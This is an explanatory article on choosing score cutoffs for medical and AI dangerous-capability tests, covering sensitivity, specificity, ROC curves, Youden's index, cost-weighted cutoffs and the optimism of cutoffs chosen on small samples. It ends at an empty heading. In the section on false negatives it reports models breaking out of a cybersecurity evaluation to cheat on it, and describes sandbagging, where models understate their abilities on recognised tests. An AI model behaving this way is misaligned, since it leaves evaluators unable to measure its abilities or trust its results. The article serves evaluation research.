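# Choosing cutoffs for dangerous-capability tests from few cases, and whether they hold for new models

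## Test scores, cutoffs and the two kinds of error

A dangerous-capability test examines whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The test usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high is too high. The cutoff is the score at or above which a result counts as positive. Doctors have the same problem with blood tests, and medical statisticians have spent decades working out how to choose a cutoff and how to tell whether it will still work on the next group of patients. AI developers came to the problem recently and often have far fewer cases to learn from. Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine, and one invented example can introduce it.

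### One cutoff, four outcomes

Suppose a company uses a filter that scores each message sent to its chatbot from 0 to 100, with higher scores for messages that look more like requests for help with a weapon. To check how well the filter works, the company asks experts to sort 200 messages without seeing the scores. They judge that 50 are real requests for help with a weapon. These are the positive cases, which truly have the property the test looks for. The other 150 are negative cases.

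The experts' judgement is the reference standard, the independent way of finding out which cases are truly positive. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for doing this and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. Experts sorting messages will make some errors, so their judgement is not a gold standard.

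The company sets its cutoff at 60 and counts:

| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 60 or more | 40 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 55 |
| Score below 60 | 10 (false negatives) | 135 (true negatives) | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the test flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 135 out of 150, or 90%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 10%.

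Both figures come from reading down a column, which groups messages by what they really are. An employee looking at a flagged message doesn't know that, and has to read along a row instead. Of the 55 flagged messages, 40 are real requests, so the positive predictive value is 73%. Of the 145 that passed, 135 are harmless, so the negative predictive value is 93%. People often confuse these two readings. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, compares the mistake to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog.

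Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of positive cases among all cases. Prevalence in the sample is 25% only because the company put the sample together that way. In real traffic, perhaps one message in a thousand is a request for help with a weapon. Out of 50,000 messages at that rate, the filter would catch 40 of the 50 weapon requests but also flag 4,995 harmless messages, so fewer than one flagged message in a hundred would be a weapon request. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* (Bujang, 2026) points out that this is why screening programmes for rare conditions often look for a very high specificity, sometimes above 99%.

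That calculation held sensitivity and specificity constant, but they are not fixed properties of the filter. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that a medical test's sensitivity and specificity vary from one setting to another, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. Similarly, a filter that catches 80% of blunt requests may catch far fewer once people learn to disguise them.

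### Moving the cutoff

Nothing forces the company to cut at 60. The same 200 messages give these results at four different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Positive cases flagged (of 50) | Negative cases flagged (of 150) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 3 | 40% | 98% |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 80% | 90% |
| 40 | 47 | 45 | 94% | 70% |
| 20 | 50 | 90 | 100% | 40% |

Each lower cutoff catches more dangerous messages but also stops more harmless ones. This trade-off exists because the two groups' scores overlap, and only a better filter, not a different cutoff, could remove the overlap. The sensitivity and specificity at a given cutoff are together called an operating point, and the table lists four.

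The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the operating point for every possible cutoff, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that the filter flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where the filter flags everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between these corners, while a perfect filter's curve would pass through the top left corner.

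The area under this curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. The 50 positive and 150 negative messages make 7,500 possible pairs. With the scores grouped as in the table and ties counted this way, the positive message scores higher in about 92% of pairs, so the filter's AUC is 0.92. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

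A high AUC, such as 0.92, doesn't show where to set the cutoff. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, describe the AUC as the average sensitivity over all possible false-positive rates, which include rates no company would accept. Very different tests can also share an AUC. For example, a second filter could give top scores to five out of six dangerous messages and score the sixth no differently from harmless ones, and its AUC would also be 0.92. It would catch 83% of dangerous messages without any false alarms, so a company that can't tolerate false alarms should prefer it. But to catch 94%, it would have to flag about 64% of harmless messages, compared with 30% for the original filter, so a company that needs to catch that many should avoid it. Choosing between operating points requires a judgment about how bad each kind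 of error is, even when a company uses a formula such as Youden's index.

### What dangerous-capability tests are for

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model "can enable a particular actor" to accomplish, or in some cases what the model can accomplish by itself, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Alignment evaluations separately test whether the model behaves as its makers intended. Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers run many of the tests themselves. They also rely increasingly on outside evaluators, who often get limited access to the model and days rather than weeks to work with it,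 according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Developers usually act on a test result under an "if-then commitment". If a model can give novices meaningful help with a weapon, for example, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors its use. Some frameworks also include halting development. In these policies, a "capability threshold" is the level of ability that triggers these steps, described in terms of what a model can do in the world. A cutoff is a test score that people use to judge whether a model has reached that threshold.

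### Prompts as cases and models as cases

Cutoffs turn up in AI safety at two levels, and the same statistics mean rather different things at each.

The hypothetical filter checks prompts and answers, so each message is a case. Real systems of this kind exist. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (2026) describes plans from 2024 for classifiers that analyse both what users type and what the model writes, updating a score as the answer grows. A developer can collect thousands of these messages, and a person can usually classify one by reading it.

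At the level of models, a case is a whole model, and the question is whether it belongs among the dangerous ones. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, draws the same distinction for a tool that looks inside a model for signs that its safety training is missing or damaged. Messenger tested 14 models and chose the cutoffs by looking at the same 14, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. The tool runs 16 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of three concepts on every model, but the extra prompts only make each model's score steadier and don't add cases. Seven of the models were base models without safety training or versions altered to weaken it, so catching or missing one of them changes sensitivity by 14 percentage points, compared with two points for one message in the filter example.

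The reference standard is harder to come by as well. Nobody can tell whether a model could help a novice make a weapon just by inspecting the model, and nobody should run the experiment that would be fully convincing. Researchers use substitute tests instead, and their results can conflict. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing multi-stage work. A model could easily count as a positive case if the standard is written protocols and a negative case if it is laboratory work, and every sensitivity figure would change with that choice.

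### Why ruling out depends on sensitivity

Developers often want to use a negative test result to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards. A test used this way is a rule-out test, meaning that people take its negative result as evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need proof that the models would give such help.

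The error that matters most here is the false negative, which Charnock and colleagues define for this setting as a dangerous capability that exists but remains undetected. A short formula shows how much a negative result should reassure anyone:

odds of a positive case after a negative result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In the filter example, the odds that a message is dangerous are 50 to 150, or one to three, before testing. With the cutoff at 80, a negative result multiplies those odds by 0.60 / 0.98, or 0.61. This hardly helps, since 30 of the 177 messages that pass are dangerous, which is 17% compared with 25% before testing. With the cutoff at 40, the multiplier drops to 0.06 / 0.70, or 0.09, and only 3 of the 108 messages that pass are dangerous. Lowering the cutoff makes specificity a good deal worse, which raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.4, but the gain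 in sensitivity lowers it by a factor of ten.

Medical students learn from the mnemonic "snout" that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. Trevethan adds that this holds only when sensitivity is extremely high. For a test meant to rule out cancer, Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki say the usual practice is to fix sensitivity in advance, for example at 99%, along with a specificity that doctors can accept. Specificity still matters because a test that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity but never clears anyone.

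Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, want clinicians to drop the rule because the value of a negative result also depends on specificity and prevalence. Their text suggests that negatives are more trustworthy from a test with low sensitivity and high specificity than from one with high sensitivity and low specificity, but their own table shows the opposite at every prevalence they tried, and the formula agrees with the table. They are right that prevalence matters, though. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, a negative result is right 94% of the time when a fifth of cases are positive, but only 50% of the time when four fifths are. If a dangerous capability becomes more common among new models, a negative result on an unchanged test is less likely to be right with each generation.

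Low prevalence can also make a test that misses most cases look reliable. Trevethan lists a test for carpal tunnel syndrome with a sensitivity of 5% and a negative predictive value of 96%. The test missed 19 out of 20 people who had the condition, but its negative results were nearly always right because only about 4% of the sample had it, judging by the published figures. Similarly, a developer whose tests have correctly cleared many harmless models has learned almost nothing about whether those tests would catch a dangerous one.

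False negatives are a particular worry in AI testing because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, while a model that fails may only have had poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds this asymmetry into a mathematical model of testing. It takes the highest level of danger that the tests detect as the estimate, and assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. That assumption does not quite hold, because models sometimes cheat. CSIS recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and obtained information that helped them cheat on it, although the break-in is itself fair evidence of cyber ability. Models may also recognise a test and understate their abilities, which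 is known as sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations that still work when this happens among its priorities.

Sensitivity can only be measured on positive cases. When no model has yet shown a capability, there are no such cases, so evaluators have to rely on judgement to rule it out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its capability threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

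## How a cutoff is chosen: Youden's index and the cost of errors

People often pick a cutoff with a formula, and the oldest and best known is Youden's index, or J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that flags positive and negative cases at the same rate has a J of 0, and one that flags negative cases at a higher rate has a negative J, down to −1 if every result is wrong. On the ROC plot, J is the height of an operating point above the diagonal chance line. In the filter example, a cutoff of 60 gave a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. The chance line is at 10% there, so the operating point is 70 percentage points above it and J is 0.70. Schisterman, Perkins and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal cut-point and its corresponding Youden index to discriminate individuals*, use J to mean the greatest height on the curve. People who use the index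 to choose a cutoff pick the one that reaches this height.

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, originally meant the index as an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them really differ. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, say that most people now use it only to find a cutoff, and would like doctors to return to the original use. They add that Youden saw that the two errors do different kinds of harm, since a missed disease can delay treatment while a false alarm uses up resources that sick patients need. But Youden also wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", which is rarely true when someone uses it to set a cutoff.

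### Two overlapping groups

Suppose a test's scores follow a normal distribution in each group. Negative cases average 100 and positive cases average 120, both with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is 0.92, the same as the filter's.

At a cutoff of 110, halfway between the averages, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% and J is 0.68. No other cutoff gives a higher J. Raising it to 111, for example, would lose 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity and gain only 2.3 of specificity. The two bell curves cross at 110, and above that score a case is more typical of the positive group than of the negative one.

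That doesn't mean a case scoring 111 is probably positive. Whether to flag it depends on how rare positive cases are and how harmful each kind of error is.

### The cutoff that costs least

Doctors have had a method for taking both into account since at least the 1970s. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making*, used statistical decision theory to set cutoffs according to health costs or financial costs. Write p for the prevalence, and call a false negative a miss and a false positive a false alarm. The average cost per case is then:

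p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Each cost is the extra harm a wrong verdict does compared with a correct verdict on the same case. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki's longer formula lists the costs of correct verdicts separately and subtracts them, which gives the same result.

Now lower the cutoff very slightly from some score c. The newly flagged cases all score about c. Let f₁(c) and f₀(c) be the heights of the positive and negative bell curves at that score. The change avoids misses in proportion to p × f₁(c) and adds false alarms in proportion to (1 − p) × f₀(c). It's worth continuing to lower the cutoff as long as the misses avoided are worth more than the false alarms added, so the cheapest cutoff is where the two balance:

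f₁(c) / f₀(c) = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) = λ

The left side is also the slope of the ROC curve at that cutoff, because lowering the cutoff slightly raises sensitivity in proportion to f₁(c) and the false-positive rate in proportion to f₀(c). The curve is steep at the bottom left, where cutoffs are high, and flattens towards the top right. Rare positive cases or more serious false alarms increase λ and raise the cutoff, while more serious misses lower both.

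For the two bell curves, the natural logarithm of f₁(c) / f₀(c) is:

((c − 100)² − (c − 120)²) / (2 × 10²) = (c − 110) / 5

Setting this equal to ln λ gives a cheapest cutoff of 110 + 5 ln λ.

If 5% of cases are positive, (1 − p) / p is 19. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, λ is 0.19 and the cutoff is about 101.7. When the two are equally bad, λ is 19 and the cutoff is about 124.7. For 10,000 cases, of which 500 are positive, the totals are roughly as follows, counting a false alarm as one unit of cost:

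| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 100 | Cost if a miss counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101.7 | 97% | 57% | 17 | 4,110 | 5,790 | 4,130 |
| 110 | 84% | 84% | 79 | 1,510 | 9,440 | 1,590 |
| 124.7 | 32% | 99% | 341 | 64 | 34,100 | 405 |

If a miss and a false alarm have equal costs, the lowest-cost cutoff is the one with the fewest errors, and so the highest accuracy. That cutoff misses two thirds of positive cases and makes barely fewer errors than calling every case negative, which would produce 500 misses and no false alarms. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, warns that accuracy is misleading in this way when a disease is rare.

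Nobody knows the costs precisely, but a rough estimate gets most of the benefit. Suppose a company believes that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm when the true figure is 100. It will set the cutoff at 105.2 instead of 101.7, and the cost of its errors will be about 9% above the minimum. With a cutoff of 110, it would be 63% above the minimum. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, goes further and says that it's enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That seems too lax, since a miss that is twice as bad as a false alarm and one that is 100 times as bad call for cutoffs almost 20 points apart.

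### The cost ratio hidden in J

The chance line has a slope of 1, so the ROC curve is furthest above it where the curve's own slope is 1. Maximising J therefore minimises the expected harm from errors only when λ is 1, that is, when a miss is (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of cases are positive, maximising J amounts to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

This is because J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, however many cases each represents. Among the 10,000 cases above, a point of sensitivity is 5 positive cases and a point of specificity is 95 negative ones. Youden's description is accurate only if half of all cases are positive.

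Because the index does not depend on prevalence, the relative costs it implies for misses and false alarms change with prevalence. In the filter example, J is highest at a cutoff of 60. A quarter of the company's 200 sorted messages were weapon requests, so using J in that sample implies that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. If one message in a thousand is a weapon request in real traffic, J still gives 60, but now implies that a miss is 999 times as bad. Smits gives a medical example. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so using J for both implies that missing a cancer matters less in a man, and it's hard to imagine an oncologist who thinks that.

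Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki advise against using J for cancer screening because it weighs sensitivity and specificity equally, although misses are much more serious than false alarms. They're right to be wary, but J already puts a heavy weight on each miss when a disease is rare. Because nobody chose that weight to match the harm of a miss, it could be too low or too high.

For the PSA blood test, which screens for prostate cancer, Silveira and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% at a cutoff of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre. At a cutoff of 1.1, sensitivity is 83.4% and specificity is 38.9%. J is 0.14 at the higher cutoff and 0.22 at the lower one. If 100 of every 1,000 men tested have prostate cancer, the lower cutoff would find 63 more of the cancers and flag 494 more healthy men, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. At that rate of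 cancer, choosing the cutoff with the higher J means accepting up to nine extra false alarms per extra cancer. Whether eight is acceptable depends on how a biopsy affects a healthy man and how much good early treatment does, and J doesn't take either into account.

The cost ratio implicit in J is sometimes reasonable. When a disease is rare, J treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm. Smits describes a health system where this makes sense because a positive screening result only leads to a visit to the doctor. When a disease is common, J puts more weight on false alarms, which makes sense if a positive result leads straight to an invasive procedure. Smits objects only to using J by default. When the prevalence and costs are still unknown, as they often are early in a test's development, he advises reporting the AUC and not setting a cutoff yet.

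When each case is a whole model, nobody knows what share of new models has a given dangerous capability, so we can't work out how heavily Youden's index (J) weighs a missed dangerous model relative to a false alarm. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't always wait to find out. It would do better to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, even if the number is little more than a guess, because other people can then dispute it.

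### Other ways to choose

Every cutoff in the two-bell-curve example minimizes the expected harm from errors if one miss is as bad as a certain number of false alarms, so we can compare rules by the number each one implies. The last column of this table gives that number for each rule, assuming 5% of cases are positive.

| Rule | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
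| Sensitivity of 99% | 96.7 | 99% | 37% | 270 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 103.6 | 95% | 64% | 69 |
| Highest J | 110 | 84% | 84% | 19 |
| Closest to the top left corner | 110 | 84% | 84% | 19 |
| Highest F1 score | 119.5 | 52% | 97% | 2.8 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 123.3 | 37% | 99% | 1.3 |
| Fewest errors | 124.7 | 32% | 99% | 1 |

The most familiar formula after J picks the operating point closest to the top left corner of the ROC plot, where a perfect test would be. It minimises (1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)². It gives the same cutoff as J here only because the two groups are equally spread out. If the positive cases had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, J would give a cutoff of 112.4, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. The corner rule would give 108.9, with 71% and 81%, which is the right choice only if one miss is as bad as about 30 false alarms. It's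 hard to see why anyone would minimise the sum of two squared error rates. Unal (2017), in *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis*, says that the clinical meaning of the squared term is unknown.

A minimum sensitivity is easier to defend, particularly for a rule-out test, because it directly limits the error that matters most. It also doesn't require an estimate of prevalence. But people tend to choose round numbers without checking how they affect the false-positive rate. In the example, increasing the minimum sensitivity from 95% to 99% raises the false-positive rate from 36% to 63%. Accepting a number that someone else chose is even easier. *OptimalCutpoints*, an R package for choosing cutoffs by Lopez-Raton and Rodriguez-Alvarez, sets the required sensitivity or specificity at 85% unless the user changes it.

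The opposite approach is to fix the false-positive rate. This suits a company whose staff can check only a limited number of alerts a day. It needs only negative cases, which are usually much easier to collect, though with few of them the true false-positive rate may be far from the target. But the rule doesn't guarantee any minimum sensitivity. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the example test misses 63% of positive cases. Metz recommends keeping false positives low when a disease is rare or a false alarm leads to risky surgery, but accepting more of them when finding positive cases matters above all. Both considerations apply to a rare and catastrophic capability, and λ determines which one outweighs the other.

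Machine-learning researchers often use F-scores. The most common, F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which they call recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

The F1 formula leaves out correctly cleared cases. Unlike J, F1 depends on prevalence, so the mix of cases in the test set affects the cutoff. In the example, F1 peaks at a cutoff of 119.5 if 5% of cases are positive but at 108.4 if half are. If a researcher tunes a filter on a balanced test set and then runs it on real traffic, where positives are rarer, the cutoff won't maximize F1. Variants such as F2 put more weight on sensitivity, but they still need a test set with the right prevalence.

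The diagnostic odds ratio is a worse choice than any of these. It divides the odds that the test flags a positive case by the odds that it flags a negative one. Smits wrote in 2010 that it was the most popular index for setting cutoffs on medical tests, but Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn that it produces extreme cutoffs. In the example, the odds ratio is lowest at a cutoff of 110, where it is about 28, and rises to about 140 at both 90 and 130. Maximising it would therefore push the cutoff towards flagging everything or nothing.

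Many people choose a cutoff by looking at the scores. MedCalc's *ROC Curve Analysis*, a guide to a statistics program, plots sensitivity and specificity as separate curves and calls the point where they cross optimal in its example. In the two-bell-curve example, the sensitivity and specificity curves cross at 110. Metz observed that a cutoff usually has to be "chosen arbitrarily", and that a radiologist's own cutoff for calling an image suspicious depends partly on personal style. A person choosing by eye can consider consequences that a formula leaves out. But nobody else can repeat the choice on new data to see how much the cutoff would have changed. It is also easy to place the cutoff in whatever gap separates the cases at hand, which makes the accuracy measured on those cases too high.

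### How much the cutoff varies from sample to sample

All these figures depend on knowing the two bell curves exactly and on new cases following them. In practice, people estimate the curves from a sample, and chance variation in the sample affects some rules for choosing a cutoff much more than others.

Unal drew 1,000 simulated samples in each of several situations and compared the chosen cutoffs with the true ones. He included two further rules. One maximises sensitivity multiplied by specificity. The other, Unal's own "index of union", looks for the cutoff where sensitivity and specificity are both as close as possible to the AUC. With equally spread bell curves 1.68 standard deviations apart, a slightly weaker test than the one in the example, and 50 cases per group, the typical errors were:

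| Rule | Typical error of the cutoff, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Highest J | 0.29 |
| Highest product | 0.24 |
| Closest to the top left corner | 0.19 |
| Index of union | 0.18 |

These are square roots of the mean squared errors that Unal reports. On the example's scale, J would typically be off by almost 3 points and the corner rule by about 2. J needed 200 cases per group to match the corner rule's precision with 50. For a very weak test, with the groups only half a standard deviation apart, J's typical error with 50 cases per group was about half a standard deviation, more than twice the corner rule's. *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers* reports the same ranking for studies that follow patients over time and lose track of some of them. In its hardest setting, J had a larger error with a sample of 400 than the corner rule did with 50.

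More recent simulations suggest that J performs less badly for strong tests. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, fitted bell curves to samples of 100 cases per group and measured the range covering the middle half of the chosen cutoffs. When the groups were 0.2 standard deviations apart, this range was 0.65 standard deviations for J and 0.11 for the corner rule. When they were 2.5 apart, it was 0.10 for J and 0.12 for the corner rule. Ghosal also read cutoffs directly from the raw data, and those cutoffs varied by similar small amounts under all four rules, even for the weakest test. That is hard to reconcile with Unal's results, so the safest conclusion is that J is unstable for weak tests and may be no worse than the other rules for strong ones.

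The cutoff that maximises J varies so much because J is nearly flat around its peak. In the two-bell-curve example, J falls only from 0.68 to 0.62 when the cutoff moves from 110 to 105. With 50 cases per group, 105 will look better than 110 by chance in roughly one sample out of five. The index of union gives a steadier cutoff because it penalises any cutoff where either sensitivity or specificity is above the AUC and the other is below it, which rules out many of the accidental peaks.

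Because J is so flat, a misplaced cutoff can greatly reduce sensitivity while barely changing J. Sensitivity falls from 93% at a cutoff of 105 to 69% at 115, although J is the same at both. Unal found a similar pattern in real data on heart-failure patients, 43 of whom died within two years. With heart rate as the predictor of death, maximizing J gave a cutoff of 99 beats per minute, which caught 33% of the deaths with a specificity of 92%. The corner rule gave 85, which caught 63% with a specificity of 59%. J was 0.24 at the first cutoff and 0.21 at the second. With blood sodium as the predictor, maximizing J instead gave a cutoff that caught 93% of the deaths with a specificity of only 48%.

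The steadier rules have an advantage only if the cutoffs they choose are near the right one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and 5% of cases are positive, a cutoff within 2 points of 110 is too high, even if a rule chooses it consistently.

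## Why a cutoff picked on few cases looks too good

When the best cutoff varies from one sample to the next, the cutoff that does best in any one sample does so partly by luck. Measuring accuracy on the same cases counts that luck in the test's favour. Optimism is the amount by which accuracy on the data used to choose a cutoff exceeds accuracy on new cases, and it can be large when there are few cases. It affects any post hoc cutoff, meaning one chosen, by formula or by hand, after seeing the scores used to report accuracy. A prespecified cutoff avoids this problem because it is fixed before anyone sees those scores.

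### Ten cases

Suppose a researcher has only ten cases. The five positive cases score 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the five negative cases score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5.

| Cutoff | Positive cases flagged (of 5) | Negative cases flagged (of 5) | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |

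Youden's index (J) is the same for cutoffs of 4 and 6. A researcher who wants a rule-out test would choose 4, and could truthfully report that the test caught every positive case. But the cutoff is 4 only because the lowest of these five positive cases happened to score 4. The next positive case might score 3, and nothing in the ten scores makes that unlikely.

The researcher could make the test look better still by quoting the sensitivity at 4 and the specificity at 6, both 100%. Real studies sometimes come close to this. *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis* (Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues, 2019) describes a Brazilian study of a questionnaire for children with asthma and allergies, which reported a sensitivity of 100% for scores above 3 and a specificity of 93% for scores below 7. Cilluffo and colleagues object that both figures come from the sample in which the researchers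 maximised them. The two figures also belong to different cutoffs, so together they don't describe how well either cutoff works.

### Picking the best point picks favourable errors

Each point on a small-sample ROC curve is the true operating point plus chance error. If a cutoff really catches 84% of positive cases, an estimate from five of them will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and an estimate from fifty by about 5. For a cutoff named in advance, these errors average out to zero over many samples. They no longer do when someone compares several cutoffs and keeps the best, because the cutoff that scores highest usually does so partly by being good and partly through favourable errors.

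A short argument shows that this always pushes in the same direction. Write J(c) for the true value of J at a cutoff c, and Ĵ(c) for its value in the sample. Let c\* be the cutoff that is truly best and ĉ the one that looks best in the sample. Then:

average of Ĵ(ĉ) ≥ average of Ĵ(c\*) = J(c\*) ≥ average of J(ĉ)

The first step holds because ĉ is defined as the cutoff with the highest J in each sample. The equality holds because c\* doesn't depend on the sample, so the errors in its estimated J average out. The last step holds because no cutoff has a higher true J than c\*. Optimism, the difference between the first and last terms, has two parts. On average, the chosen cutoff looks better in its sample than any cutoff really is, and it does worse on new cases than c\* would.

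Simulations by Cilluffo and colleagues can be used to measure both parts. In one scenario, the two groups' scores follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example, so the highest possible J is 0.68. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 people, about 30 of them positive cases, and picked the cutoff with the highest J in each. On those samples, sensitivity and specificity both averaged 87%, giving a J of 0.74. On new cases, the same cutoffs would average 84% and 82%, giving a J of 0.65. The optimism is about 0.09, and roughly two thirds of it comes from the chosen cutoff looking better on its own sample than any cutoff really is. When the curves were three standard deviations apart, the optimism fell to 0.06, because a stronger test leaves less room for error in either direction.

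Even a worthless test can look good when its cutoff is picked on few cases. Suppose the scores are random, so that the true J is 0 at every cutoff. Five positive and five negative cases can line up in 252 different orders, all equally likely. In 45 of them, or 18%, some cutoff has a J of 0.6 or more in the sample. The highest J in the sample averages 0.31. With 50 cases in each group, the average is still 0.12.

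### Perfect sensitivity from the lowest positive score

The researcher in the ten-case example chose 4 by setting the cutoff at the lowest score among the positive cases. This rule is natural for anyone afraid of missing something dangerous, but it guarantees an apparent sensitivity of 100%, whatever the scores are.

We can work out exactly what to expect on a new case. Suppose there are n positive cases and one more arrives from the same source. That makes n + 1 scores, and before anyone looks at them, each is equally likely to be the lowest. The test misses the new case only if the new case is the lowest, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). So the expected sensitivity on a new positive case is:

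1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

For five positive cases this is 83%, and for ten it is 91%. These figures hold for any distribution of scores, provided the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and no two scores tie. Ties would raise them slightly, because a score equal to the cutoff counts as positive.

An average of 83% hides a lot of variation, and the size of that variation is just as easy to find. Pick any level of sensitivity s, and find the score that a share s of all positive cases would exceed. True sensitivity ends up below s only if every one of the n positive cases scored above that point. Each does so with probability s, so the chance that they all do is sⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the level that true sensitivity falls below one time in twenty:

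| Positive cases used to set the cutoff | Apparent sensitivity | Expected sensitivity on a new positive case | One time in twenty, true sensitivity is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

With five positive cases, a researcher who reports perfect sensitivity has a one in twenty chance that the test misses more than 45% of positive cases. To reach a true sensitivity of at least 99% in 19 samples out of 20 with this rule, a researcher would need 299 positive cases.

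The result also holds for a worthless test. If the scores are random, a cutoff at the lowest of five positive scores will still catch 83% of new positive cases on average, but it will also flag 83% of the negative ones. An apparent sensitivity of 100% is therefore no evidence that the test works. The only evidence is the specificity, which was 80% in the ten-case example. If the researcher would have used the lowest positive score whatever the negative cases scored, that 80% is not biased upward. But it rests on only five negative cases, and a test with a true specificity of just 34% would classify at least four of the five correctly one time in twenty. If the researcher instead chose 4 because only one negative case scored above it, the specificity is too high as well.

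### How large the exaggeration is in simulated studies

Most medical researchers choose the cutoff that maximises J instead of one that catches every case, so their estimates of both sensitivity and specificity tend to be too high. Statisticians have warned about this bias since at least 1986, when Linnet and Brandt published *Assessing diagnostic tests once an optimal cutoff point has been selected*. Ewald (2006) made the same case with simulated data in *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research*.

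The best-known figures come from Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*. They simulated 2,000 studies for each of several scenarios, chose the cutoff with the highest J in each study and compared the apparent accuracy with the true accuracy. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the median estimate of each was about 90% with a sample of 40 and 86% with a sample of 200.

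The six-point difference means that the median small study reported a miss rate of 10% when the real one was 16%, understating it by more than a third. The bias in sensitivity was larger when prevalence was low, because the same total sample then contains fewer positive cases.

Leeflang and colleagues also report that in published research, the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.71 times higher in studies with data-driven cutoffs. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 84% has an odds ratio of about 28. Multiplying that by 1.71 gives 47, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. This falls between the simulated results for samples of 40 and 200, which is some support for the simulations, but not strong support. Researchers who fix a cutoff in advance may also be more careful in other ways, or may be working with a more mature test on more typical patients, and either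 could lower the accuracy they report.

### Two studies on real patients

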